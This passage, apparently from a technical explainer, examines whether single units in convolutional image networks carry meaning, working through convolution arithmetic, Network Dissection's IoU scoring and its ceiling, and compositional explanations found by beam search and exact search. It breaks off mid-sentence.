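# Do individual neurons in convolutional networks carry meaning? Compositional explanations and feature visualisation

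## Convolutional units and what it means for one to carry meaning

A convolutional neural network is a program that passes an image through a stack of layers, each of which slides small filters over the output of the layer before it. Engineers use these networks to classify photographs, locate objects in them and trace the objects' outlines. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), in *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture, date the networks' dominance in computer vision to roughly 2012 to 2020, after which transformers, a design first built for text, took over. A convolutional network learns its filters from example images, so a trained network is a very large collection of unlabelled numbers.

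Researchers have therefore asked whether the individual parts of such a network, usually called neurons, correspond to things people have words for, such as dogs, windows or blue water. The answer depends on what counts as a neuron and what someone means by saying that a neuron "means" dog.

### One image through one filter

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of brightness values. A filter (or kernel) is a smaller grid of weights. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, describe how the filter slides across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies every weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. These sums form a new grid.

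For example, a 5 × 5 image could be black (0) except for a white block (1) at the lower right, and a 3 × 3 filter could have negative weights on its left side and positive weights on its right.

```
         image        filter      sums       activation map   enlarged map
row 1    0 0 0 0 0    -1 0 1      0  0  0    0 0 0            0  0    0  0    0
row 2    0 0 0 0 0    -1 0 1      0  2 -2    0 2 0            0  0.5  1  0.5  0
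row 3    0 0 0 1 1    -1 0 1      0  2 -2    0 2 0            0  1    2  1    0
row 4    0 0 0 1 1                                            0  1    2  1    0
row 5    0 0 0 1 1                                            0  1    2  1    0
```

The filter moves two pixels at a time (a stride of 2), and a border of zeros one pixel wide surrounds the image (a padding of 1). With image width i, filter width k, stride s and padding p, the new grid has (i + 2p − k)/s + 1 values on each side, rounded down. Here that is (5 + 2 − 3)/2 + 1 = 3.

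At the central stop, the filter covers rows 2 to 4 and columns 2 to 4. Two white pixels lie under its right-hand weights and none under its left-hand weights, so the sum is 2. One stop further right, the same two white pixels lie under the negative weights, so the sum is −2. The layer then applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the activation map, the grid of values that this filter produces for this image, with one value per position. The filter gives high values where the picture goes from dark on the left to bright on the right, and zero elsewhere.

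The map is smaller than the image, so it has to be enlarged to show which part of the image a high value belongs to. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) places each map value at the centre of the image region that produced it, then fills the remaining pixels by bilinear interpolation, which takes a weighted average of the nearest map values. In the example, those centres are the first, third and fifth pixels of the first, third and fifth rows. A cut-off then turns the enlarged map into an activation mask, the set of pixels where the value is high. With a cut-off of 1.5, the mask consists of three pixels, all in the third column.

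Those three pixels are black. The white block starts in the fourth column, so the mask and the block do not overlap, even though the white pixels alone produced the response. On a real photograph the offset is usually small compared with the object, but it means that an enlarged map gives only a rough location of what produced the response.

With real networks, researchers set the cut-off for each filter separately, using its own recorded activations. The 2017 method keeps the top 0.5%. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) keeps the top 1%. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) defines the mask more generally, as the positions where the activation lies between a lower and an upper limit, so researchers can also study moderate activations.

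### Channels, and why one of them counts as a neuron

A colour image has three channels, which are grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Each filter spans all three. In an example from Li and colleagues, a 5 × 5 × 3 filter on a 32 × 32 colour image multiplies 75 pairs of numbers at each position, adds a constant, and produces a 28 × 28 map. Six such filters produce six maps, which become the input channels of the next layer. That layer's filters therefore measure 5 × 5 × 6, and ten of them produce ten new maps, each 24 × 24. Many networks also include pooling steps, which shrink each map by keeping, for example, only the largest value in every 2 × 2 block.

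The input channels have names because people decided what each would record, whereas a channel ten layers in has only a position in a list. The research is about whether such a channel responds to something people can name.

Strictly, each value in each map is the output of its own neuron, but the literature on interpretation usually counts channels instead. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, list 256 units for the last convolutional layer of their networks, each with a 13 × 13 map. Counting positions would give 43,264 neurons. Channels are counted because one filter, with one set of weights, produces the whole map, so the 169 positions compute the same function on different patches of the image. If a dog moves from the left of a photograph to the right, the high values in the map move with it, apart from small effects of stride and the image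 border. Below, "unit" always means one channel of a convolutional layer, and "neuron" in the works discussed usually means the same. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use "neuron" more broadly, for any single number computed from the input, which includes directions (weighted combinations of a layer's units).

Counted this way, a unit returns a grid of values for each image, whereas a neuron in the strict sense returns one number, so researchers have to decide what to do with the grid. Some compare it, pixel by pixel, with the outlines of labelled objects. Others reduce it to its highest value and compare whole images. Bau and colleagues do both in the 2020 paper. The choice can change the conclusion about what a unit detects. A unit that responds only to dogs' noses would match the outline of a dog badly, but its highest value might separate photographs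 with dogs from photographs without them very well.

### How much of the image one value depends on

The receptive field of a map value is the region of the input image that can influence it. For the single 3 × 3 filter above it is 3 × 3 pixels, and it grows with every layer. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives the width for a network with one path from input to output as

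r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) × (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₗ₋₁),

where kₗ and sₗ are the filter width and stride of layer l, and the product is 1 for the first layer. Adding a second 3 × 3 layer to the example gives r = 1 + 2 + 2 × 2 = 7. Each value in the second layer depends on a region 7 pixels wide, already wider than the toy image.

The formula gives the theoretical field, which is the whole region that could affect a unit. Zhou and colleagues measured how much of it has an effect in practice. They took the images that activated a unit most, made about 5,000 copies of each with an 11 × 11 patch covering a different spot, and recorded how much the activation changed. They then centred the results on the point of highest activation and averaged them. In the network they had trained on scenes, the deepest layer they measured had a theoretical field 195 pixels wide and a measured field about 72 pixels wide.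 Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, likewise found that influence fills only a fraction of the theoretical field, and that it follows a bell curve.

Even 72 pixels can include much more than the object at the centre. A high activation over a dog's head may be partly due to the collar, the lead or the grass, and the activation map alone is not enough to separate their effects.

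### Training without pressure to be interpretable

Training starts from arbitrary weights. A program feeds the network labelled images, measures how far its answers are from the labels, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The labels for Zhou and colleagues' scene network named 205 kinds of place, such as bedroom or art gallery, but did not mark objects such as beds or paintings. The error depends only on the final answer, so a network that classifies bedrooms correctly gets the same score whether one unit tracks beds, forty units track them jointly, or the intermediate layers represent nothing a person would recognise.

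Bau and colleagues note in the 2017 paper that one can mix a layer's outputs together by a rotation and have the next stage first undo it. The layer's individual outputs are then blends, but the network's answers stay the same. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that single units match human categories. Bau and colleagues describe such networks as "not constrained to decompose problems in any interpretable way", so if a unit in one of them does match a category, the match has some cause other than an instruction to produce it.

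*From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) reviews concept bottleneck models, which take the opposite approach. Training ties each neuron in one layer to a named concept, such as wing colour, and the later layers compute the answer from those neurons. This requires concept labels on the training images as well as task labels, and it fixes in advance what each neuron is supposed to stand for.

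### Four claims inside "this unit means dog"

For a network without such ties, a researcher who says that a unit "means" dog, or "is a dog detector", could be making any of these claims:

- Selective response: the unit is more active when a concept is present than when it is absent.
- Full description: a stated description accounts for the unit's behaviour at all activation levels, including low ones and zero.
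- Human predictability: a person who has seen an explanation, whether in words or pictures, can predict which new images will activate the unit.
- Use by the network: the unit's response to the concept affects the network's output.

Showing that a unit responds selectively to something does not establish the other claims about its meaning. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, warn that a neuron might respond robustly to dogs without being specialised for dogs. Suppose a researcher tests a unit on 1,000 labelled photographs: 100 with a dog, 100 with the front of a car, and 800 with neither. The researcher counts the unit as "active" on a photograph if its highest value passes some cut-off. It is active on 80 of the dog photographs, 30 of the car photographs and 10 of the rest.

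The unit clearly responds selectively to dogs, since it is active on 80% of photographs with a dog and about 4% of those without. But it also responds selectively to car fronts, since it is active on 30% of photographs with a car front and only 10% of those without, counting those with dogs. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several concepts with no evident connection. Because a unit can be selective for more than one concept, selectivity alone cannot establish what the unit means.

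Researchers test whether a neuron responds selectively to a concept by comparing its activations on labelled images with and without that concept. If the images are ordinary photographs, the comparison shows only a correlation. Dogs in photographs tend to appear with lawns and leads, so a neuron that seems to respond to dogs may be responding to those instead. Lee and colleagues distinguish this from causal evidence, which researchers get by changing the input and measuring how the neuron's activation changes. For example, a researcher could edit a dog out of a picture and leave the lawn in place.

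Neither "dog" nor "dog or car front" fully describes this unit. "Dog" is wrong on 60 of the 1,000 photographs, because 20 dogs leave the unit inactive and 40 photographs without a dog activate it. "Dog or car front" covers 110 of the 120 photographs that activate the unit, but it also wrongly predicts activity on 70 car fronts, which raises the total errors to 100. The longer description is therefore a worse predictor, even though it includes both things the unit responds to. It omits whatever distinguishes the 30 car fronts that activate the unit from the 70 that don't, and the labels may contain no word for that. Even a description with no errors at this cut-off would be incomplete, because it would leave out how strongly the unit responds and all of its activity below the cut-off.

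To test a full description of a unit, researchers need activations from across the whole range and from images both with and without the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues aim for a human-readable approximation of the function from input to activation, including inputs that do not activate the unit. Looking only at the strongest responses is not enough, because if the twenty photographs with the highest activations all show dogs, "dog" and "animal" both fit every one. Overlap scores such as intersection over union, which compare an activation mask with a concept's outline, do penalise a label for being too broad, but only relative to the chosen activation cut-off.

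To test whether people can predict the unit's responses, an experimenter has to show them the explanation, then show them new images and count how often they correctly guess which ones activate it. Someone who has seen those twenty dogs would do well at choosing between a dog and a mountain, but would have to guess between two car fronts of which only one activates the unit. The result therefore depends heavily on which images the experimenter picks, and someone could get a good score on easy pairs without knowing that the unit also responds to some car fronts. A good label does not guarantee that people can predict the unit, and it is not strictly necessary either, because a person might learn from pictures what the 30 car fronts have in common without being able to say it.

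Even if a unit responds reliably to dogs, the later layers might give its map almost no weight, in which case the response would make no difference to any answer. Evidence about whether the network uses the response comes from interfering with the unit. In the 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues force a unit's output to zero (ablation), leave the rest of the network as it is, and measure the change in accuracy for each class separately. If ablating the invented unit made the network worse at recognising cars but not dogs, the network would be using the unit, but there would be no sign that it was using the response to dogs. A null result is harder to interpret, because several other units may carry the same information, and the network can then lose one of them without any visible change in its answers.

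## Matching a unit to a single labelled concept

Researchers can study what a unit responds to by showing people the images that activate it most and asking what they have in common. Zhou and colleagues did this in 2014 for their scene network and for a network of the same design trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 object classes. For each unit, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw 60 images with the most active region highlighted. They named the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and categorised the theme, from simple colours up to whole scenes. In every layer, around 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their images.

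The scene network was trained only on place labels, but 141 of the 256 units in its last convolutional stage detected objects. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each to a different type. The number of units per object correlated moderately (0.54) with how common the object was in scene photographs, but strongly (0.84) with how often it was the best single clue to the kind of place. This suggests that object units appeared because objects help tell places apart.

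Labelling units by hand is slow when a network has thousands of them. Network Dissection, a method Bau and colleagues published in 2017, instead uses a set of images that people have labelled in advance.

### How Network Dissection scores a unit

The images come from Broden, a probing dataset that Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections. It has labels for 1,197 concepts in six categories: objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. For example, a pixel on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels apply to whole images. The average number of images per concept ranges from 38 for scenes to 59,250 for colours.

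For each unit, the procedure is:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the value that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of map positions, counting all images together.
3. Enlarge each map and use that value as the cut-off for the activation mask.
4. Compare the masks with the labelled pixels of every concept, using intersection over union (IoU).
5. Give the unit the label of the concept with the highest IoU, and count it as a detector of that concept if the score is above 0.04.

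Suppose a unit's masks contain 500 pixels, a concept covers 1,000 pixels, and 300 pixels belong to both. Together they cover 500 + 1,000 − 300 = 1,200 pixels, since adding the two areas counts the shared pixels twice. The IoU is therefore 300/1,200 = 0.25. This is lower than the 60% of the masks' pixels that lie on the concept, because the union also includes the 700 concept pixels that the masks miss.

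Bau and colleagues add up the pixels over the whole dataset before dividing, so a unit gets one score per concept. A photograph that activates the unit but doesn't contain the concept enlarges the union and lowers the score. The sums include only images with labels in the concept's category, so the score for "striped" depends only on images with texture labels.

### The ceiling on the score

Keeping only 0.5% of activations limits how high the IoU can be. Suppose grass covers 5% of all pixels and a unit's mask covers 0.5%, all of it on grass. The intersection is 0.5% of the pixels and the union is 5%, so the IoU is 0.1. No unit could score higher on grass, even one that responded to all grass and nothing else. In general, the highest possible IoU is the smaller of the two areas divided by the larger.

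The limit is somewhat looser in practice because the sums leave out some images. If a unit responds mainly in the images that are included, its mask covers more than 0.5% of their pixels.

This matters a lot for colours, because every Broden pixel has one of eleven colour names and each name covers about 9% of the pixels on average. Against a colour of that size, a mask covering 0.5% of the pixels can reach an IoU of at most about 0.055. A unit that responds only to such a colour might therefore barely pass the 0.04 threshold.

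A looser activation cut-off raises this ceiling and also changes which labels units receive. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the method, varied the share of activations they kept from 0.25% to 4%. With larger shares, more units received labels for colours and textures. One unit matched paintings and another matched horses at the strict cut-off, but "brown" was the best label for both at a loose one. This is partly because larger masks fit larger concepts better. But it also shows that both units' weaker responses spread well beyond paintings and horses, so those labels describe only the units' strongest responses.

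### How many units passed

MIT CSAIL, where the method originated, has published scores for individual units. Its *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* reports scores for the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early network with five such layers, trained on the 205 place categories. Of the 256 units, 99 passed the threshold: 51 matched objects, 36 matched textures, and the other 12 matched scenes, parts, materials or a colour. The best score was 0.19, for cars. Some concepts matched several units, such as trees (six) and grass (five), so the 99 units cover only 61 concepts.

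The 2014 network had the same design and training categories, yet the workers identified 141 object units in it, almost three times as many. Much of the gap probably arises because the workers judged only whether a theme fitted the top 60 images, whereas IoU also falls when the mask misses part of the concept.

The kind of concept that units match changes with depth. In AlexNet, Bau and colleagues found mostly colours and textures in the early layers and more objects and parts in the last one. In 2020, they examined VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, trained on images of 365 kinds of place. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer matched 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The number of matched parts peaked two layers earlier, at 25.

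These counts are not comparable with those from 2017. The later study kept the top 1% of activations, which doubles the highest possible score for large concepts. It also took its concept masks from a segmentation model, a network that outlines objects automatically, and matched units against 1,825 concepts. Some of the extra concepts were artificial parts, such as the left half of an object.

The 2017 studies compare networks by counting the different concepts that units in the last convolutional layer match. Zhou and colleagues rank ResNet first, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on places matched more concepts than those trained on ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the count favours networks with more units, and VGG came first when they divided by the number of units. Widening AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units also produced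 more concepts, with almost no change in accuracy, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few.

The training task greatly affected which concepts the units matched. In self-supervised training, a network learns from images or videos without human labels. In MIT CSAIL's *48/256 units covering 21 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, the units of an AlexNet trained to predict the sounds accompanying video frames matched cars, heads and many banded textures. MIT CSAIL's *37/256 units covering 13 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* lists mainly textures for a network trained to predict the camera's own movement, including nine units labelled "veined". A network trained to add colour to grey photographs developed almost no colour detectors, presumably because it never received colour as input. Bau and colleagues therefore suggest that units come to represent whatever the training task requires.

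Details of training with no obvious connection to meaning also affected the counts. Batch normalisation, a technique that rescales activations to speed up training, substantially reduced the number of matched concepts, although accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Restarting from different random weights had little effect on the counts.

More recent work has dropped the pixel labels. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) compares a numerical representation of each unit with representations of phrases such as "an image of a close-up of" followed by a concept. In the last layer of a ResNet50v2, this method labelled 146 units with concepts in the dog category, 34 in the insect category and 32 in the food category. It can use any concept someone can write down as a label, but the score no longer measures which part of the image activates the unit,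 such as the dog or the lawn around it.

### What a score above 0.04 establishes

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the cut-off of 0.04 is "surprisingly low" and that nobody has explained it. Even the best published examples reach an IoU of only about 0.3, and few units pass the cut-off even in ResNet, which had the most detectors. Mu and Andreas also found low scores, with a mean IoU of 0.059 for single-concept labels in the image network they studied.

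The ceiling is one reply to this objection, but how much it helps depends on the concept's size. The table assumes a mask covering exactly 0.5% of the pixels. The table's third column gives the share of the mask that must lie on the concept for the score to reach 0.04, and the last column gives the share expected if the mask were placed at random.

| Pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Share of mask needed for 0.04 | Share by chance |
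|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 19% | 2% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 81% | 10% |
| 20% | 0.025 | out of reach | 20% |

A score of 0.04 is a demanding standard for a concept that covers a tenth of the pixels, because the ceiling accounts for almost all of the low score. For a concept that covers half a percent, a perfect match would score 1, so the ceiling does not explain a score of 0.04. A unit can pass there with 92% of its strongest responses outside the concept. Most of the objects people would like to find in a network, such as lamps or dogs, are probably nearer the top of the table than the bottom.

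In every row where a unit can pass, passing requires far more overlap than chance would produce. Passing is therefore reasonable evidence that the unit responds selectively to the concept, at least among its strongest activations, but weak evidence for anything more specific. It doesn't mean that the unit responds to the concept more than to everything else combined.

Coarse maps also lower the scores. In VGG-16, the last convolutional layer has a 14 × 14 map for an image 224 pixels wide, so neighbouring values are 16 pixels apart. An enlarged map with that spacing cannot follow the outline of a chair leg or an aeroplane's wing. Outlining objects is hard even for a network built to do it. The segmentation model that Bau and colleagues used in 2020 had a mean IoU of only 23.4% on objects.

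A unit with a low IoU can still separate images well. Unit 150 in that VGG-16 had an IoU of 0.09 with aeroplanes. Bau and colleagues applied a single cut-off to the unit's highest value on each ImageNet photograph to sort aeroplanes from other objects. Balanced accuracy, which gives both groups equal weight, was 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. The network had been trained on a different collection of photographs. The evidence that this unit responds selectively is much stronger than its IoU alone suggests, but the same may not be true of every unit that passes.

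The exact position of the cut-off is arbitrary. In the AlexNet layer with 99 detectors, about 70 more units just miss it, with scores that round to 0.03 or 0.04, while only 17 units score 0.10 or more. No gap in the scores separates detectors from the rest. Bau and colleagues say that moving the cut-off changes the number of detectors but leaves the order of the networks stable. That is enough for comparing networks, which was their main purpose, but the statement "39% of units are detectors" is meaningful only relative to the chosen cut-off.

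Scores from early in training are another reason for caution. MIT CSAIL's *166/384 units covering 20 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* shows AlexNet's fourth layer after only about 1,100 training steps. Forty-three per cent of the units already met the threshold, many of them as grass detectors, with scores up to 0.14. Broden classes grass as an object, but a unit this early in training is more likely to respond to a green or finely textured surface. For the last convolutional layer, MIT CSAIL's *88/256 units covering 29 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* records nearly as many detectors early in training as the 99 found much later. Further training doubled the number of concepts and changed some labels, including unit 2's from grass to tree and unit 230's from sky to skyscraper. The variety of concepts is therefore a better indication of what a network has learned than the number of units above 0.04.

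Bau and colleagues also had people check the labels. Workers saw 15 images with a unit's most active patches highlighted and said whether a phrase described most of those patches. The test included only units that people had already agreed on how to describe, which were 194 of the 256 in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels in that layer, compared with 91% of the descriptions written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

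Zhou and colleagues break these results down by category. In the last convolutional layer, workers accepted 75% of the automatic labels for object units but only 39% of those for texture units, although they accepted 96% of the human descriptions of the same texture units. Textures make up over a third of the detectors in the AlexNet list, so the total probably overstates how many units have a label that people would accept. However, the test covered 194 units, nearly twice the number that passed the 0.04 cut-off, so it probably included labels from below the cut-off. Workers may have accepted a higher percentage of the labels above it.

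A passing score is far from a full description of a unit, because it uses only the top 0.5% of activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) makes the same criticism of a later method that also relies on the highest activations. The workers' check involved no new images, so it did not test whether people can predict the unit's response. Only ablation could show whether the network uses that response.

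A unit with a low score may still have a meaning. Lee and colleagues point out that the method assumes a comprehensive set of labelled concepts. Zhou and colleagues note that a unit might detect the corner of a room, which has no label in Broden. A unit that responded only to the legs of wooden stools would also score low on "chair".

A unit with a good score can also respond to things its label doesn't cover, because each unit is given only its best label. In GoogLeNet, unit 759 of one layer has an IoU of 0.144 with aeroplanes, more than three times the cut-off, but Bau and colleagues report that it also activates on white ellipsoids.

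## Describing a unit with a logical formula

Network Dissection labels each unit with at most one concept. In 2020, Mu and Andreas extended it by allowing a label to be a formula that joins several concepts with AND, OR and NOT. They call such a formula a compositional explanation.

A formula selects pixels, just as a single concept does. "Water OR river" selects every pixel with either label, "dining room AND table" selects the pixels with both, and "water AND NOT blue" selects the water pixels that lack the label "blue". Researchers can therefore calculate the IoU between a formula and a unit's activation mask in the usual way. A formula's length is the number of concepts in it, so Network Dissection is the same method with a maximum length of 1.

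Mu and Andreas tried this on the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on the 365 place categories of the Places365 dataset. They probed the units with scene photographs from ADE20K, which has labels for 1,105 scenes, objects, parts and colours. As in Network Dissection, each unit's activation mask contained the top 0.5% of its activations.

### How the search builds a formula

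With 1,105 concepts and three ways of joining them (OR, AND, AND NOT), there are about 12 billion formulas of three concepts, counting different orders separately. Scoring each one against every pixel in the dataset would take far too long. Mu and Andreas instead use beam search, which extends only the best formulas found so far:

1. Score every concept on its own and keep the ten best.
2. Join each of those ten to every concept in each of the three ways, and score the results (about 33,000 formulas).
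3. Keep the ten best new formulas and extend them in the same way.
4. Stop at the maximum length and report the formula with the highest score.

For unit 483, the best single concept is "water", with an IoU of 0.14. "Water OR river" raises the score to 0.15, and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" raises it to 0.16. Mu and Andreas describe the unit as firing for water that isn't blue. Whether the scores justify that description depends on how concepts are selected for a formula.

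### When an extra concept raises the score

Suppose a formula shares I pixels with a unit's mask, and the two together cover U pixels. The score is I/U. Now suppose we use OR to add a concept that shares no pixels with the formula and has *a* pixels inside the mask and *b* outside it.

The shared area grows to I + *a*. The union grows only to U + *b*, because the *a* pixels were already part of the mask and so already in the union. The score rises if

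(I + *a*)/(U + *b*) > I/U.

Multiplying out gives IU + *a*U > IU + I*b*, which simplifies to

*a*/*b* > I/U.

So the new concept raises the score whenever its ratio of pixels inside the mask to pixels outside is higher than the current score. If the concept overlaps with the formula, the same rule holds, but *a* and *b* count only the pixels the formula doesn't already cover.

This condition is easy to meet when the score is low. For example, if I = 100 and U = 1,000, the score is 0.100. A concept with 40 pixels inside the mask and 260 outside has a ratio of 40/260 = 0.154, which is above 0.100, so it is added to the formula and the score rises to 140/1,260 = 0.111. Yet only 40 of the concept's 300 pixels, or 13%, are in the mask, which marks the unit's strongest responses.

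AND NOT works the other way round, by removing pixels from the formula. Suppose it removes *c* pixels inside the mask and *d* pixels outside. The shared area falls to I − *c*. The union falls only to U − *d*, because the *c* pixels still belong to the mask. The score rises if (I − *c*)/(U − *d*) > I/U, which simplifies to

*c*/*d* < I/U.

Continuing the example from 140/1,260 = 0.111, suppose that excluding a colour removes 5 pixels inside the mask and 160 outside it. The ratio 5/160 = 0.031 is well below 0.111, so the score rises to 135/1,100 = 0.123. Plain AND follows the same rule because it also only removes pixels, the ones the new concept does not cover.

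For unit 483, the rule supports a weaker claim than the formula's wording suggests. The search added "AND NOT blue" when the score was about 0.15, so the term had to remove fewer than 0.15 pixels inside the mask for every pixel it removed outside. That allows up to 13% of the blue water to be inside the mask. If the true figure were 10%, it would be twenty times the 0.5% expected by chance. The unit would then respond selectively to blue water, and the search would still exclude it. The formula establishes that the unit's strongest responses cover blue water less densely than other water, but not that the unit ignores blue water.

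### Why longer formulas score higher

When Mu and Andreas raised the maximum formula length from 1 to 10 concepts, the mean IoU over the 512 units rose from 0.059 to 0.099, an increase of 68%. They saw diminishing returns beyond ten concepts.

Some increase was inevitable because a limit of ten still allows every shorter formula, so the best available score can never fall as the limit rises. The method caps the formula's length but does not penalise longer formulas. At a score of 0.059, any concept with more than about 5.6% of its pixels in the mask will raise the score. The search also chooses each formula on the same images used to calculate its final score. With over a thousand concepts to choose from, some of which appear in only a few images, a few terms may match those images by chance. For this reason, La Rosa and colleagues warn that researchers can raise IoU artificially by lengthening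 the formula, and that they should read it together with other measures.

Still, the bar is well above chance, and the rise varies greatly between units. The table gives the scores that Mu and Andreas report for five of them.

| Unit | Best single concept | Length 1 | Up to length 3 | Up to length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 106 | bullring | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 3 | auditorium | 0.094 | 0.177 | 0.230 |
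| 7 | vineyard | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.133 |
| 0 | reception | 0.075 | 0.106 | 0.107 |
| 24 | fireplace | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.060 |

The label "bullring" was too narrow for unit 106. The longer formula, which includes volleyball courts, baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds but excludes football fields, more than triples the score. Adding orchards and corn fields to vineyards more than doubles unit 7's score. For both units, the formula describes the strongest responses much better than any single label does.

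For unit 24, by contrast, adding "buffet" and "pulpit" to "fireplace" raised the score by 0.005. The seven further terms in its longest formula, including "microwave" twice, added another 0.002. Unit 0 got nearly all of its improvement from "work surface" and "bar". The later terms in its formula, for ticket counters, button panels, desks, tables, home offices, bottles and drawers, together added only 0.001. The finished formula doesn't show which terms matter and which barely do, so a reader needs the score at each step.

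Longer formulas are also more varied. At length 1, 15 units were labelled "pool table" and 12 were labelled "house", and only 42% of the labels belonged to a single unit. At length 3, 97% of the formulas were unique, and at length 10 all of them were. Mu and Andreas take this as evidence that the units are considerably more specialised than their single labels suggest. They may be, but uniqueness is weak evidence for it, because with 12 billion three-concept formulas to choose from, two units with slightly different masks would probably get different formulas even if the difference were unimportant.

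The scores remain low in absolute terms. La Rosa and colleagues measured what share of a unit's mask its formula covers, using three-concept formulas for a ResNet-18. The average was 15%, so even within the top 0.5% of activations, the formulas missed about 85%. Mu and Andreas suggest that noisy activations, mistakes by the units and concepts missing from the labels may explain the rest.

### Why most formulas are lists joined by OR

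Mu and Andreas print formulas for consecutive units, without picking out good examples. Of the first 32 three-concept formulas, 28 use only OR. La Rosa and colleagues likewise found that most formulas in their experiments join concepts with OR.

One reason is that only OR can increase the area a formula shares with the unit's mask. AND and AND NOT can improve the score only by removing pixels outside the mask. If a formula covers 15% of the mask, its score cannot exceed 0.15 without OR, even if every pixel outside the mask is removed, because the uncovered 85% stays in the union.

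The other reason is that most pairs of concepts never share a pixel in the labels. "Bullring AND tennis court" selects nothing, and "bullring AND NOT tennis court" is the same as "bullring", so only OR can help with such a pair. AND and AND NOT matter mainly when the concepts are of different kinds, such as an object and a colour, or an object and the scene around it.

OR is therefore common partly because of the score and the labels, so its frequency doesn't by itself show that most units respond to a mixture of separate things. Mu and Andreas determined separately, by looking at images, whether the items in a list have something in common.

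A list of concepts can obscure a simpler description, as it does for unit 32. The unit's best single label is "red", with an IoU of 0.045. Its best formula of length 3 is "fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring", which omits "red" and has an IoU of 0.058. When Mu and Andreas looked at the images, they described it as a unit for red things. The limit on IoU for large concepts may have contributed by letting a few rarer scenes that contain a lot of red score higher than the colour itself.

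### What beam search can miss

Beam search can miss the best formula because it keeps only the partial formulas with the highest scores at each step. If two concepts are useful only in combination with a third, the search may discard the pair before adding the third.

La Rosa and Gilpin found that beam search missed the best three-concept formula for unit 30 of a ResNet-18. It returned "balcony interior OR control tower OR dinette", with an IoU of 0.0875. The best formula is "(table AND dining room) OR balcony interior", with an IoU of 0.1001.

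To reach that formula, the search must keep "table AND dining room" after its second step. The pair competes with "balcony interior OR" followed by any concept that adds a little to it. "Balcony interior" already scores 0.075 alone, and a few such additions are enough to fill the beam. The search also cannot reach the formula by starting from "balcony interior", because it adds concepts one at a time to the whole formula it has built. "(Balcony interior OR table) AND dining room" excludes the balconies, since no balcony pixel has the scene label "dining room".

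A wider beam and a longer formula did not solve this problem. Mu and Andreas used a beam of ten rather than five, and for what appears to be the same unit they list the same three concepts and the same score after rounding. When they allowed ten concepts, the score reached only 0.089, below the 0.100 that three well-chosen concepts achieve.

Keeping ten formulas at each step rather than one does help with other units. In Mu and Andreas's list, the best single concept for unit 28 is "alley", but its three-concept formula starts with "medina OR kasbah" and adds "alley" last. A search that kept only the top candidate at each step would have started with "alley", so it could not have built the formula in that order.

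### Faster searches

Plain beam search is slow because it compares tens of thousands of formulas with the unit's mask pixel by pixel. In 2023, La Rosa and colleagues reduced this work with a quick estimate of each candidate formula's score. For each image, they record how many pixels a concept covers and how many of those are in the mask. They also record the smallest rectangle that encloses the concept and the largest rectangle that fits inside it. These rectangles limit how much two concepts can overlap.

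The program uses these numbers to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's score. For OR, for example, the shared area is at most the sum of the two concepts' shared areas, and never more than the whole mask. If the bound is too low for the candidate to enter the beam, the program skips the exact calculation.

Across 100 units, plain beam search calculated the exact score of 39,656 formulas per unit on average. Estimates from the concepts' areas alone reduced this number to 23,602. Adding the overlaps with the mask reduced it to 5,990, and adding the rectangles reduced it to 129. The time per unit fell from more than an hour to less than two minutes.

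The method skips only candidates that could not have entered the beam, so it finds the same formula as plain beam search. It also loses any formula that beam search drops too early.

### A search that guarantees the best formula

La Rosa and Gilpin, in work they released in November 2025 and revised in May 2026, search the whole space of formulas up to a given length. They first rewrite the score as

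IoU = I/(M + E),

where I is the number of pixels the formula shares with the mask, M is the size of the mask and E is the number of formula pixels outside the mask. M is fixed for a given unit, so the search only has to keep track of I and E.

They then divide the pixels into those with exactly one label and those with several. For pixels with one label, the program can calculate each operator's effect exactly from the concepts' counts, without processing the pixels again. OR adds the two counts together. No such pixel can have both labels, so AND leaves no pixels and AND NOT removes none from the formula.

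For pixels with several labels, the counts give only a range. Suppose a unit's mask contains 60 of them in some image, and that concept A covers 30 and concept B covers 50. The two must share at least 20, because 30 + 50 is 20 more than 60, and they can share at most 30. The limits are then:

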